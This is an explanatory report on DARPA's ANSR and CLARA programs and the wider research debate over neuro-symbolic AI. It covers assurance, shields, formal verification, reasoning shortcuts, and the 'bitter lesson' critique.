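# DARPA's ANSR program and the neuro-symbolic case for safe, trustworthy AI

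## DARPA's ANSR program: aims, design and results

Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) is a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk technology for the US Department of Defense. DARPA (2022) announced it in June, noting that high levels of autonomy were still hard to achieve despite better machine learning. The program tests whether drones and other autonomous systems become trustworthy when they combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, two kinds of AI that have mostly developed separately.

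A neural network learns patterns from data by adjusting numerical weights. Symbolic reasoning means drawing conclusions by applying explicit rules to explicit concepts, as in logic or a computer program. Neuro-symbolic AI is any system that combines the two. For example, a neuro-symbolic drone might use a neural network to recognize a red car in a camera image and a written rule to stay out of a no-fly zone.

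"Assured" refers to assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave safely and as intended. Engineers start from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. They can test the system against it or attempt formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the system, or a model of it, meets the specification. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it.

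ANSR concerns systems built for one kind of job, not frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) or the wider problem of alignment, which is making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. ANSR still overlaps with work on both, because people must decide how far to trust behavior that a machine learned from data.

### Why DARPA started the program

DARPA's call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), argues that neural networks generalize poorly beyond their training data, give little insight into why they produce a given output, and can fail when the weather changes or an adversary tampers with the input. It adds that engineers who find such a defect can only retrain the network, which may not remove the defect or improve generalization. DARPA also considered the industry's preferred remedy, ever larger models, unsustainable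 and poorly suited to military users with little data and computing power.

Older autonomous systems had the opposite strengths. Their designers wrote condition-based rules, finite state machines (programs that move between a fixed list of states) and equations for the physics. Engineers can take such software apart, reuse the pieces and formally verify them. But it handles camera images and other messy sensor data poorly, and it has no rules for situations its designers didn't anticipate. DARPA cited Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common sense, which had tens of millions of rules and was still inadequate for many real-world tasks.

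DARPA hypothesized that several weaknesses of machine learning arise because neural networks cannot take in background knowledge and because they treat each data set as unrelated to the others, although real observations often share an underlying cause. It therefore expected algorithms that acquire symbolic knowledge and reason with it at scale to be more robust, generalize to new situations and supply evidence for assurance.

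In the solicitation, DARPA sketches how training might work. An ordinary network adjusts its weights in small steps to fit the data better. In DARPA's version, these steps alternate with a search for a combination of equations or small programs that reproduces the same data. The procedure then scores the neural and symbolic representations together, and repeats until the symbolic part stops changing. Once trained, the system would keep revising its answer until it agreed with both representations. Because the symbolic part can hold rules explicitly, analysts could check those rules against a specification.

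DARPA presented this as one possibility among many, and the evidence for it was slim. DARPA cited a study in which a system learned small, verifiable programs and did not crash in an unfamiliar environment. In another study, symbolic reasoning corrected a neural network's estimates of objects' positions and orientations, with accuracy 30–40% above the baseline in several cases.

The more practical motive came from an earlier DARPA program, Assured Autonomy, which had worked on assuring physical systems with machine-learning components. It produced verification tools, a framework for assurance cases, and monitors that detect when a learned component meets unexpected inputs or behaves oddly. When a monitor raises an alarm, a fallback routine takes over. This keeps the system safe, but DARPA found that brittle neural networks trigger the fallback so often that the mission suffers. For example,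 a search drone that lands whenever fog confuses its camera avoids crashing but can't complete its search. ANSR was meant to improve the learned component so that the system would seldom need the fallback.

DARPA accordingly defined a "trustworthy" system by three conditions:

- It is robust both to changes that are realistic in its domain and to changes that an adversary chooses.
- It has the support of an assurance framework that creates and analyzes different kinds of evidence about safety and risk.
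- It is predictable with respect to some specification and models of "fitness".

### The mission and the plan

ANSR's test mission is an autonomous surveillance flight over a dense, busy city. At present, a soldier flies the drone remotely, watches the video, distinguishes adversaries from noncombatants and decides where to look next. In the ANSR version, the soldier only marks an area of interest. The drone must choose its route and build a "common operating picture", a shared account of who and what is in the area, which people are friendly, hostile or neutral, and which corridors are safe.

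The drone would also carry an "effects payload", a term the solicitation does not define. In military usage, it covers weapons as well as non-lethal means such as jamming. DARPA wanted the payload on board to shorten the time between detecting something and acting on it. A human supervisor would control the payload's release, but the drone would do everything else autonomously, including navigating between buildings. DARPA therefore asked for strong guarantees of collision avoidance and mission performance.

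DARPA divided the work into four technical areas. The first develops the neuro-symbolic algorithms, and the second develops specifications and assurance methods for them. The third supplies the drone platform, the simulator and the practice problems. The fourth is a red team that tries to break the systems and refute other teams' assurance claims.

The assurance work centers on mapping where guarantees hold. A drone's possible situations and behaviors are too numerous to analyze completely, so DARPA asked for methods that divide them into "assured regions", where analysts can establish that the system meets its specification, and "regions of no-assurance", where they cannot. For example, if the specification requires a drone to stay three meters from every wall, analysts might prove that it will in winds up to a certain speed but have no proof for stronger winds. They would then estimate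 the risk in stronger winds and tell the operator.

The assured region should cover as much of the expected mission as possible. DARPA allowed teams to enlarge it by changing either the system or the specification. Relaxing a three-meter rule to one meter makes it easier to satisfy, so the assured region grows even though the drone flies exactly as before. The size of an assured region therefore means little without its specification.

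The plan had three phases:

| Phase | Length | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | Separate parts of the mission in simulation |
| 2 | 15 months | The parts combined into a complete mission |
| 3 | 15 months | Live exercises at Defense Department sites |

Phase 1 deliberately simplified the problem. Teams working on flight decisions could assume perfect perception, and teams working on perception could assume that a human guided the drone safely. Errors that arise when faulty perception feeds into flight decisions would therefore appear only from phase 2 onward.

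### Targets, teams and budget

DARPA aimed for a tenfold improvement over the baseline, a remotely piloted drone with the best machine learning of the time. It projected 60% accuracy for recognizing objects in video with a moderate amount of training data, and 30–40% or less for recognizing activities. DARPA also wanted performance to fall by less than 5% when the red team altered a scene, for instance by changing the types of vehicles or how they moved.

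The tenfold target makes sense for error rates, where it would mean going from 40% to 4%, or for mission measures such as time and human effort, but not for accuracy, since 60% cannot rise tenfold. DARPA wrote that trustworthiness is hard to quantify, and it assigned the red team to refine the metrics as well as apply them.

DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced the teams. Eight organizations work on algorithms: the University of California, Los Angeles; the University of Central Florida; the research institute SRI International; Monash University; Carnegie Mellon University; Vanderbilt University; the University of California, Berkeley; and the aerospace company Collins Aerospace. SRI, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins also work on assurance. Systems & Technology Research (STR), a defense contractor, develops the use cases, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics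 Laboratory does the testing. Since every assurance team also works on algorithms, Johns Hopkins is largely responsible for checking their claims independently.

ANSR is small by the standards of AI research. *Intelligent Partnership in War*, from the defense market analysis firm Forecast International, gives its budget as $9.62 million in fiscal 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026, about $46.6 million in all. The figures come from the Defense Department's June 2025 estimates, so the 2026 figure is a request, not actual spending. Forecast International attributes the drop in 2026 to a reorganization of budget lines and, probably, to the program nearing its end. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* gives SRI's share as $5.4 million, for TrinityNS, a framework that combines large pretrained models with logic programming.

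### What the teams have published

The published experiments took place in simulation. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes HAMERITT, the simulator that STR and Microsoft built for the program. It produces camera and depth images for neural networks, along with symbolic information such as keep-out zones, the probability that a target is in each part of the map, and relations like "the garage is to the right of the car". For the program's first evaluation, it generated more than 9,000 versions of search missions in a suburban neighborhood, varying the snow, fog, wind, foliage and camera noise. It did not yet include the denser city that DARPA had specified.

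The most informative result comes from *NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024), in which the Monash team used ANSR funding to build a complete search system and tested it in HAMERITT. A simulated drone had five minutes to find several cars in a 500-by-500-meter area, working from descriptions such as "red SUV". It had to avoid forbidden zones, and some scenarios included decoy cars that partly matched the description. A car counted as found if the drone reported its position to within five meters.

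NEUSIS has three parts. In the perception component, GRiD, a language model writes short programs that call neural networks to detect, outline and classify objects. GRiD then places these objects in three dimensions. A symbolic world model discards physically impossible detections, such as a car inside a wall, and combines repeated sightings of the same object. It reports a car only when its confidence passes a threshold. The planner, SNaC, uses a constraint solver to decide which areas to visit and for how long, then plans the route with a standard path-finding algorithm.

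Cai and colleagues compared NEUSIS with a baseline that combined the neural object detector YOLO-World and the conventional route planner Fields2Cover, both originally selected for ANSR. They also swapped the parts one at a time. The F1 score in the table combines the share of reports that were correct with the share of targets found, measured over whole missions.

| Planner | Perception | World model | Targets found | F1 score |
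|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields2Cover | YOLO-World | No | 29.6% | 4.4% |
| SNaC | YOLO-World | No | 31.7% | 6.2% |
| Fields2Cover | GRiD | No | 36.2% | 24.4% |
| Fields2Cover | GRiD | Yes | 36.3% | 30.6% |
| SNaC | GRiD | No | 40.3% | 41.3% |
| SNaC | GRiD | Yes | 61.8% | 52.1% |

The full system found about twice as many targets as the baseline. The baseline's 29.6% also overstates its performance, because YOLO-World produced many false reports and a target counted as found even if only one report was right.

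Adding the symbolic world model to the other two NEUSIS components produced the largest single gain, from 40.3% to 61.8%. A version that applied physical rules but did not combine sightings over time already reached 59.8%, so most of the gain did not need sophisticated statistics. With the baseline planner, however, the world model raised the share found by only 0.1 percentage points. Cai and colleagues note that SNaC's routes let the drone see cars from more directions, which gives the system more evidence before it makes a report. The result supports DARPA's hypothesis about explicit background knowledge, but the benefit depended heavily on the rest of the design.

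The result falls well short of DARPA's goals. The share of targets missed fell from 70% to 38%, an improvement of less than a factor of two. The benchmark includes bad weather and night scenes, but Cai and colleagues do not report how much performance drops when a scene changes, which is what DARPA's 5% goal concerns. The drone also started with an accurate map of walls, trees and roads. The experiment measured how well the system searched and did not include a formal proof or an assurance case.

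Researchers at Vanderbilt, SRI and the University of Szeged worked on the planning problem in the same family of simulators. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Shrinking POMCP*, treat the search as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of choice under uncertainty in which the drone knows its own position but has only probabilities for the targets. They divide the map into a 20-by-20 grid, and at each decision the drone moves north, south, east or west. The reward is

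R = R_target + α · R_token

where R_target is 1 for capturing a target and 0 otherwise. R_token rewards the first visit to a cell in proportion to the probability that a target is there, and α sets how much exploration counts.

Planning of this kind simulates many possible futures and is slow to repeat after every step. Zhang and colleagues save time by building the tree of futures once and following its best branch across parts of the map where targets are unlikely. The drone replans when it reaches a promising area or a step limit. The researchers report significantly shorter search times than with alternative methods. Like the Monash result, this is evidence about efficiency and only indirectly about safety.

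Formal verification of neural networks, which ANSR also helped to fund, bears more directly on assurance. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) acknowledges funding from both Assured Autonomy and ANSR. In this annual contest, a verification tool receives a neural network, a specification and a time limit. A typical specification requires that no alteration smaller than ε to a given image change the network's classification. The tool must either prove this or produce an alteration that does change it.

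Vanderbilt's entry, NNV, first looks for a counterexample by simulation. If it finds none, it computes a set guaranteed to contain every output the network could give for the permitted inputs, and checks whether that set violates the specification. A rough set is quick to compute but may be too large to show whether the network meets the specification, in which case NNV tries more exact sets until it succeeds or runs out of time. For larger networks it can instead use a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. NNV came fifth of seven ranked tools in 2025, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. When a tool verifies a region around one image, that region covers only a very small part of what a drone might see over a city.

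No program-wide results against DARPA's targets are public, and neither is any report that the live exercise took place. In September 2024, Keno and colleagues still described live field tests as future work. DARPA told bidders to budget from January 2023, which would put the end of the third phase in early January 2027. Because the teams must deliver a report after each phase, DARPA may well hold results that it has not released.

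### CLARA

DARPA has meanwhile begun a second program on the same theme, Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA). Its manager presented it to prospective bidders in February 2026 (Grosof, 2026). CLARA seeks general methods for building large systems out of many machine-learning and automated-reasoning parts. Automated reasoning is symbolic reasoning by computer, usually with logical rules. Possible uses include supply chains, wargaming and medical guidance, but CLARA has no single test mission like ANSR's drone flight.

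Grosof's diagnosis closely resembles the one behind ANSR, that machine learning applies broadly but offers weak assurance, while automated reasoning offers strong assurance but applies narrowly. But CLARA defines assurance more strictly than ANSR does. The system must be able to prove its conclusions automatically, and people who are not logicians must be able to follow the proofs. Grosof's example of what rules can do is a 2015 pilot he worked on, which checked compliance with a banking regulation about 1,000 times faster than existing practice and with about a hundredth of the false alarms. Existing practice was essentially manual, so the comparison provides little evidence of how rules would fare against modern machine learning.

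The program aims to build reasoning into the learning process. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) contrasts this with reasoning "tacked onto" machine learning, where a model only sends requests to an outside reasoning system. Large language models are eligible components.

The main technical obstacle is computing time. A complete table of probabilities for 600 true-or-false statements needs about 2^600 entries, which is more than 10^180. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 61,440 entries (60 × 2^10) are enough. One prospective bidder objected that in practice nobody knows the groups in advance, and that learning them might bring back the original difficulty. DARPA agreed that learning the structure is a challenge for the program but did not accept that it must be intractable.

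CLARA runs for two years in two phases. Teams must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning by the end of the first phase, and at least two kinds of machine learning with one of reasoning by the end of the second. The results must be fully verifiable, with error rates no higher than the state of the art, and the combined system must make correct decisions more reliably than conventionally built ones. In the first phase, the time needed to draw conclusions may grow only polynomially with the amount of knowledge supplied. In the second, the same limit also applies to training time, and systems must learn new tasks from less data than existing methods need. CLARA's accuracy requirement is more modest than ANSR's tenfold improvement, since the program mainly tests whether a system can gain proofs without performing worse.

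DARPA capped each award at $2 million and set April 17, 2026 as the deadline for proposals. DARPA's contract notice, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026), was posted eight days before that deadline and lists no awards.

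## The case for adding symbolic reasoning to neural networks

DARPA's hypothesis that neural networks need explicit background knowledge echoes an older argument from cognitive science, best known from Gary Marcus's *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). Marcus called for "robust" AI, which can be relied on to apply what it knows to a wide range of problems and to carry knowledge from one context to another, as an ordinary adult does. He considered this a more modest goal than superhuman AI, but one that must be met before AI can be trusted on roads or in hospitals.

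Marcus illustrates the problem with a simple neural network that learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, whose last digit is always 0. A person asked to copy 1111 writes 1111, but the network typically produces 1110. The rule f(x) = x applies to every digit, but the network has separate weights for each output digit, so what it learns about the others does not carry over to the last one.

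Marcus saw similar failures in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Given a prompt in which six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-2 gave the number of frogs as seventeen. Later language models answer such questions easily, so the example is no longer persuasive, but Marcus's proposal was about design. He wanted AI systems to maintain an explicit model of their surroundings, listing objects, their properties and their relationships, and to reason over it with general knowledge. Video games already keep such a model, recording where each character is and what it carries, and updating the record after every move. The world model in the Monash team's search drone, which merges repeated sightings of the same car, is another small example.

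In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) list six weaknesses of purely neural models: poor structured reasoning, a need for large datasets, difficulty using expert knowledge, opacity, a lack of guarantees, and failure when conditions differ from the training data. They consider neuro-symbolic AI probably necessary for progress, because reliable answers about objects require a model of the world. But they do not consider it sufficient, and they warn that formal methods may miss harms that are hard to quantify.

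These weaknesses concern three properties. A reliable system gives correct answers, including in unfamiliar conditions. An interpretable system lets people see how it reached an answer. A verifiable system lets them prove that it meets a specification.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, in which a neural network proposes steps and the proof-checking software Lean accepts only valid ones. The finished proof is therefore certain to be correct, but nobody can see why the network proposed a particular step.

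RAIL stands for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning, four scales on which Chiatti and colleagues place AI systems. Assurances range from none, through rules that influence training, to requirements built into the system's architecture. Interfacing ranges from hidden numerical representations to symbols with exact meanings. The scales help engineers describe a design, but Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that the scales lack formal definitions and metrics, so engineers cannot yet use them to measure how trustworthy a system is.

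### Reliability

One argument for adding symbolic reasoning is that it makes long chains of reasoning more reliable. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step chain correctly only 36% of the time. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025) argues that symbolic rules stop errors from accumulating in this way. A program that applies "A implies B" and then "B implies C" adds no error of its own, however long the chain.

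Rules can also apply beyond the training data. In d'Avila Garcez's example, a network learns to tell from images which of two towers is taller. Suppose researchers can extract from the network the rule that if X is taller than Y, and Y is taller than Z, then X is taller than Z. That rule holds for any number of towers, and the same pattern applies when comparing the sizes of numbers.

D'Avila Garcez proposes to build AI by repeating a cycle. Developers partly train a network, extract rules from it, reason about those rules, put the corrected knowledge back into a more compact network and train again. They check the extracted rules for "fidelity", or how closely the rules match the network's behavior. He calls extraction the main bottleneck and says that for large language models it is daunting and may be impossible. A rule with high fidelity can still be false, because it repeats the network's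 mistakes about the world. Exact reasoning then carries those mistakes into every conclusion drawn from the rule.

Another claimed benefit is that a system with rules needs less data. Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher, trained systems to answer questions such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), Mao says that a purely neural system needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. The neuro-symbolic version needs a tenth as many, and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many.

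*Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) describes a system in which neural networks learn to recognize individual concepts and fixed programs carry out operations such as filtering and counting. Once a network can recognize "green", the system can use that concept in new questions without learning it again. Leslie Kaelbling, who worked with Mao at MIT, cautions in the same Scientific American article that rules reduce accuracy in subjects with many exceptions. For example, "People love their children" is a useful rule but not always true.

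Controlled comparisons support this caution. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) compares neural and neuro-symbolic systems that use the same kind of network for perception. The neural system used further learned layers to produce its answer, while the neuro-symbolic one used a program written in Scallop, a language for probabilistic rules. The researchers attacked both systems with small alterations to the input, designed with full knowledge of how each system worked.

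The table shows five of the tasks, with the most accurate neuro-symbolic version for each. "Lost" is the share of the original accuracy that disappeared under attack.

| Task | Neural accuracy | Neuro-symbolic accuracy | Neural: lost | Neuro-symbolic: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add five handwritten digits | 28.3% | 96.8% | 99.1% | 11.3% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 98.5% | 31.4% | 7.1% |
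| Recognize animals and vehicles | 77.2% | 71.5% | 97.2% | 97.3% |
| Identify leaves | 86.3% | 85.0% | 60.0% | 78.6% |
| Recognize spoken words | 86.2% | 87.7% | 66.4% | 84.9% |

The rules helped greatly with arithmetic. The neural system's collapse on five-digit sums partly reflects a shortage of training examples with very large or very small totals, so the counting task is a fairer test of robustness. On that task, both systems were about equally accurate, but the neuro-symbolic one lost much less accuracy under attack. The neuro-symbolic system also learned from less data, adding three digits correctly 91.7% of the time with 5% of the training examples, compared with 17.8% for the neural system.

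Outside arithmetic, the advantage mostly disappeared. To recognize animals and vehicles, the neuro-symbolic system first identified concepts such as "has wheels" and then looked up which object had that combination. With 5% of the training data, it reached 30.1% accuracy, against 41.1% for the neural system. Unlike the rules of addition, which are exact for every pair of digits, a list of visible features describes a photograph only approximately. For example, a photograph of a plane in flight may show no wheels.

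In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) tested whether models apply a rule consistently when the image becomes more crowded. They used a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. They trained one version directly on questions and answers about images with three objects. In the other, called VLC, the model only identified the objects, and a logic circuit then applied the correct rule. The table gives the share of correct answers. Random guessing would score about 50% on the last two tasks, which have yes-or-no answers.

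| Task | System | 3 objects | 5 objects | 7 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | Trained model | 79.7% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| | VLC | 54.6% | 57.8% | 52.1% |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | Trained model | 99.8% | 46.6% | 52.0% |
| | VLC | 97.4% | 72.8% | 60.3% |
| Do all objects of the same shape share a color? | Trained model | 100.0% | 64.3% | 57.8% |
| | VLC | 96.0% | 90.0% | 92.2% |

The trained model did better on images like those it had trained on, but had not learned a rule that worked for more objects. VLC's remaining errors came from recognition. When Chen and colleagues trained VLC's vision-language model to identify objects in three-object images, accuracy on the seven-digit odd-or-even task rose from 60.3% to 83.8%.

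VLC had a considerable advantage because the researchers gave it the correct rule as a working program. The experiment therefore shows the value of having the right rule, but not that a system could find one. The model was also small, so the result is weak evidence of how frontier models would perform.

### Interpretability

Digit addition also shows what people can and cannot see inside a neuro-symbolic system. Suppose a neural network reads image A as 3 with probability 0.9 or 8 with probability 0.1. It reads image B as 5 with probability 0.8 or 6 with probability 0.2. A symbolic rule then adds the digits. If the two readings are independent, the system multiplies their probabilities:

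| Image A | Image B | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| 8 | 5 | 13 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

The system outputs 8. A user can inspect the candidate digits, their probabilities, the addition rule and every line of the calculation, and can also correct a misread digit. If image A is really an 8, correcting it changes the most likely sum to 13, with probability 0.8. A purely neural system that maps two images directly to a total may have no identifiable digit to correct.

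But the calculation does not show why the network gave 3 a probability of 0.9. The network may have responded to the shape of the curves, or to a smudge that happened to accompany 3s in the training data. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) also point out that the explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not explain how the network produced its symbols. A surveillance drone could report exactly which rule made it classify someone as hostile, but not why its network identified an object as a weapon.

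### The cost of exact reasoning

The table has only four lines, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of images, the same obstacle that CLARA faces. Addition can be handled efficiently because a program can add one digit at a time and keep a running list of possible totals, but many rules have no such shortcut. In general, adding up the probabilities of all combinations that satisfy a logical formula is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting every solution to such a formula. Nobody knows an efficient method that works in all cases.

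Researchers can reduce the amount of computation in several ways. They can compile the rules into a circuit that answers each query in time proportional to the circuit's size, but the circuit may grow exponentially with the number of rules. Scallop can skip all but the few most likely combinations. Other methods calculate upper and lower bounds and stop when these are close enough. In the digit example, checking the first two lines shows that the probability of a sum of 8 lies between 0.72 and 0.82. If the user only needs to know that it exceeds 0.7, the method can stop there.

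Approximation is often good enough for training, but Marra and colleagues point out that certifying a system in operation may require stronger guarantees and therefore much more computation. When a complete certificate isn't feasible, they suggest certifying individual components or limiting the guarantee to specified operating conditions.

### Verifiability

Developers can train a neural network to follow a rule by penalizing violations, but the network may still break the rule on new inputs. A shield enforces the rule by checking each proposed action against a specification and blocking or replacing any that violate it. It can also operate during training, when a robot that learns by trial and error might otherwise damage itself or injure someone.

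Shields can get around the difficulty of verifying large networks. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson et al., 2020) describes Revel, a system for reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. Revel combines a neural network, a simple symbolic controller that serves as the fallback, and a monitor that chooses between the two.

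Consider a vehicle that approaches a wall and can reduce its speed by 2 meters per second every second. At speed v, it needs v²/4 meters to stop, so it is safe as long as its distance from the wall is greater than that. Suppose it is 10 meters away and moving at 6 meters per second, which requires 9 meters. At each step, Revel works as follows:

1. The neural network proposes an action, such as holding the current speed for one second.
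2. The monitor predicts the result. The vehicle would be 4 meters from the wall and still need 9 meters to stop, so the monitor rejects the action.
3. The symbolic controller brakes instead. After one second, the vehicle is 5 meters away and moving at 4 meters per second, which requires 4 meters.

The vehicle stays safe at every step because either the monitor has checked the network's action or a verifier has already proved the controller's action safe. Nobody has to verify the neural network itself. In practice, the monitor considers every outcome that a worst-case model of the environment allows, not just a single prediction.

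A cautious controller could prevent the network from learning anything useful, so Revel also improves the controller. After each round of training, it searches for a new symbolic controller that imitates the combined system as closely as possible and still passes verification. The next round starts from that controller.

Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten simulated control problems. In many of them, it prevented safety violations that occurred during training with Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard method that tries to keep violations within a limit but does not prove that it will. Revel could also find better-performing controllers than earlier methods that also proved safety. Revel's proof holds only if the worst-case model, which stays fixed throughout, covers everything that can happen.

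Later researchers have extended shields to less predictable settings. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) addresses environments where outcomes are partly random, so the guarantee concerns the probability of staying safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) applies shields to sequences of actions instead of single steps, and tests them in LogiCity, a simulated city. A learned model estimates how likely each sequence is to remain safe. This lets the shield look further ahead, but the estimate can be wrong, so it does not provide the kind of proof Revel does.

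All these methods depend on knowing the situation in which the system acts. If a detector independently misses 1% of obstacles, the probability that it misses at least one in 100 encounters is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Even a shield with a flawless proof would allow the drone to fly toward a missed obstacle, because the shield has no information about it. Real errors may cluster, since fog can hide many obstacles in a row.

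*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that accounts for perception errors. The perception system reports a set of possible situations that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. A drone that cannot tell whether the way ahead is clear must therefore treat it as blocked.

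The chosen probability applies to each observation, so small risks still add up over a long flight. Such methods also assume that the perception system's calibration data are statistically interchangeable with the data it receives in use. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) notes that this assumption can fail because a system's actions change what it observes. For example, a drone that flies lower than it did during calibration sees objects from different angles, and its error rate may rise.

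### When symbols have the wrong meaning

A proof about "pedestrians" protects real pedestrians only if the system uses that symbol for them. It may not, because many neuro-symbolic systems learn what their symbols mean only from whether the final answer is correct. This can cause a failure called a reasoning shortcut, in which a model satisfies the rules but gives the symbols unintended meanings.

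Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain this with a self-driving car whose rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. During training, the car is told only whether it should have stopped, so it can classify pedestrians as red lights and still make every decision correctly. Its explanations are wrong because it reports a red light when it stops for a person, but its decision accuracy doesn't reveal this error.

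Now suppose engineers reuse the same network in an emergency vehicle, which may pass a red light if no pedestrian is in the road. A person is in the road, but the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", so the vehicle follows the rule and goes. Formal verification would not reveal the error. A verifier could correctly prove that the vehicle always stops when the "pedestrian" symbol is on, even though the symbol stays off when a person is present.

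Reasoning shortcuts also appear in experiments. Richards and colleagues found one in a sixth task, Pathfinder, where the neuro-symbolic system was supposed to identify dots in an image and trace the paths between them. Instead, it learned to signal its answer by switching a single dot on or off in the same part of every image. It was slightly more accurate than the neural system (73.4% versus 72.6%), but it lost 99% of its accuracy under attack, while the neural system lost 71%. Its explicit symbols did help the researchers discover the shortcut, which they found by plotting them.

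The most direct remedy is to label the symbols themselves, marking which of the car's training images contain pedestrians and which contain red lights. Developers can also add tasks that make the shortcut fail. If the car also trained on emergency driving, confusing pedestrians with red lights would produce wrong decisions that training could correct. Other methods change the rules to remove the ambiguity, or train several networks and treat disagreement about a symbol as a warning that the data do not determine its meaning.

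None of these is a complete solution. Extra tasks help only if they separate the meanings the system might confuse, and developers may not know those meanings in advance. Labels are more dependable, but people must produce them, which reduces the data savings that made the approach attractive. Pretrained vision-language models can supply labels more cheaply, though Marra and colleagues warn that the new system may inherit those models' mistakes. Marconato and colleagues conclude that preventing reasoning shortcuts without a large annotation cost remains an open problem.

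## The case that scaled deep learning has overtaken the approach

Critics of neuro-symbolic AI may accept that neural networks have the weaknesses Marcus describes. But many expect more data and computing power to fix them sooner than hand-written rules will, because something similar has happened several times in the history of AI.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known version of this argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton described a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which improves at first, but then progress levels off. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and eventually a more general method that can use the extra computation overtakes the program. Sutton names two such methods, learning and search (trying out many possibilities).

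The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go 20 years later. DARPA itself sponsored a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, in which statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers later dropped hand-designed features, such as edges, in favor of neural networks.

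Sutton concludes that the world is too complex for researchers to build in simple ideas about space or objects, and that they should build in only methods that can discover such ideas. Marcus proposes an explicit model of objects and their relationships, which is close to what Sutton warns against.

These examples are stronger evidence against hand-written knowledge than against symbols. A chess program searches a tree of legal moves, which is an explicit symbolic structure. According to Scientific American, Stockfish, the best chess program, still pairs such a tree with a neural network. The examples also concern performance rather than assurance, since a program can win every game even if nobody can prove anything about its next move.

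In 2025 Sutton still said that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". But in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he also said he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake large language models. He sees this as another case of the bitter lesson, because language models use massive computation but also absorb huge amounts of human knowledge from text. Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers get locked into it.

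### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has a more technical objection. Marcus (2024) quotes him in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* as saying that logical reasoning is "discrete and non differentiable" and so cannot be made compatible with gradient-based learning.

Gradient-based learning calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, then moves every weight in the direction that reduces it. Suppose a car must brake when its network outputs a probability above 0.5 that a pedestrian is present, and the network outputs 0.30 when a person is in the road. Raising the output to 0.31 is an improvement, but the car still doesn't brake. The error in the decision stays the same, so it doesn't show which way to move the weights.

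Marra and colleagues call it a misconception that the symbolic part must therefore be differentiable. One solution is to train on the probability of the right answer instead of the answer itself. In the earlier digit example, the sum of 8 had a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If 8 is correct and training raises the 0.9 to 0.91, the probability of 8 rises to 0.728. Because this probability changes smoothly, training can raise it gradually, whereas the sum itself can only jump between whole numbers. Other methods work backward from the correct sum to the most likely digits and use those as training labels.

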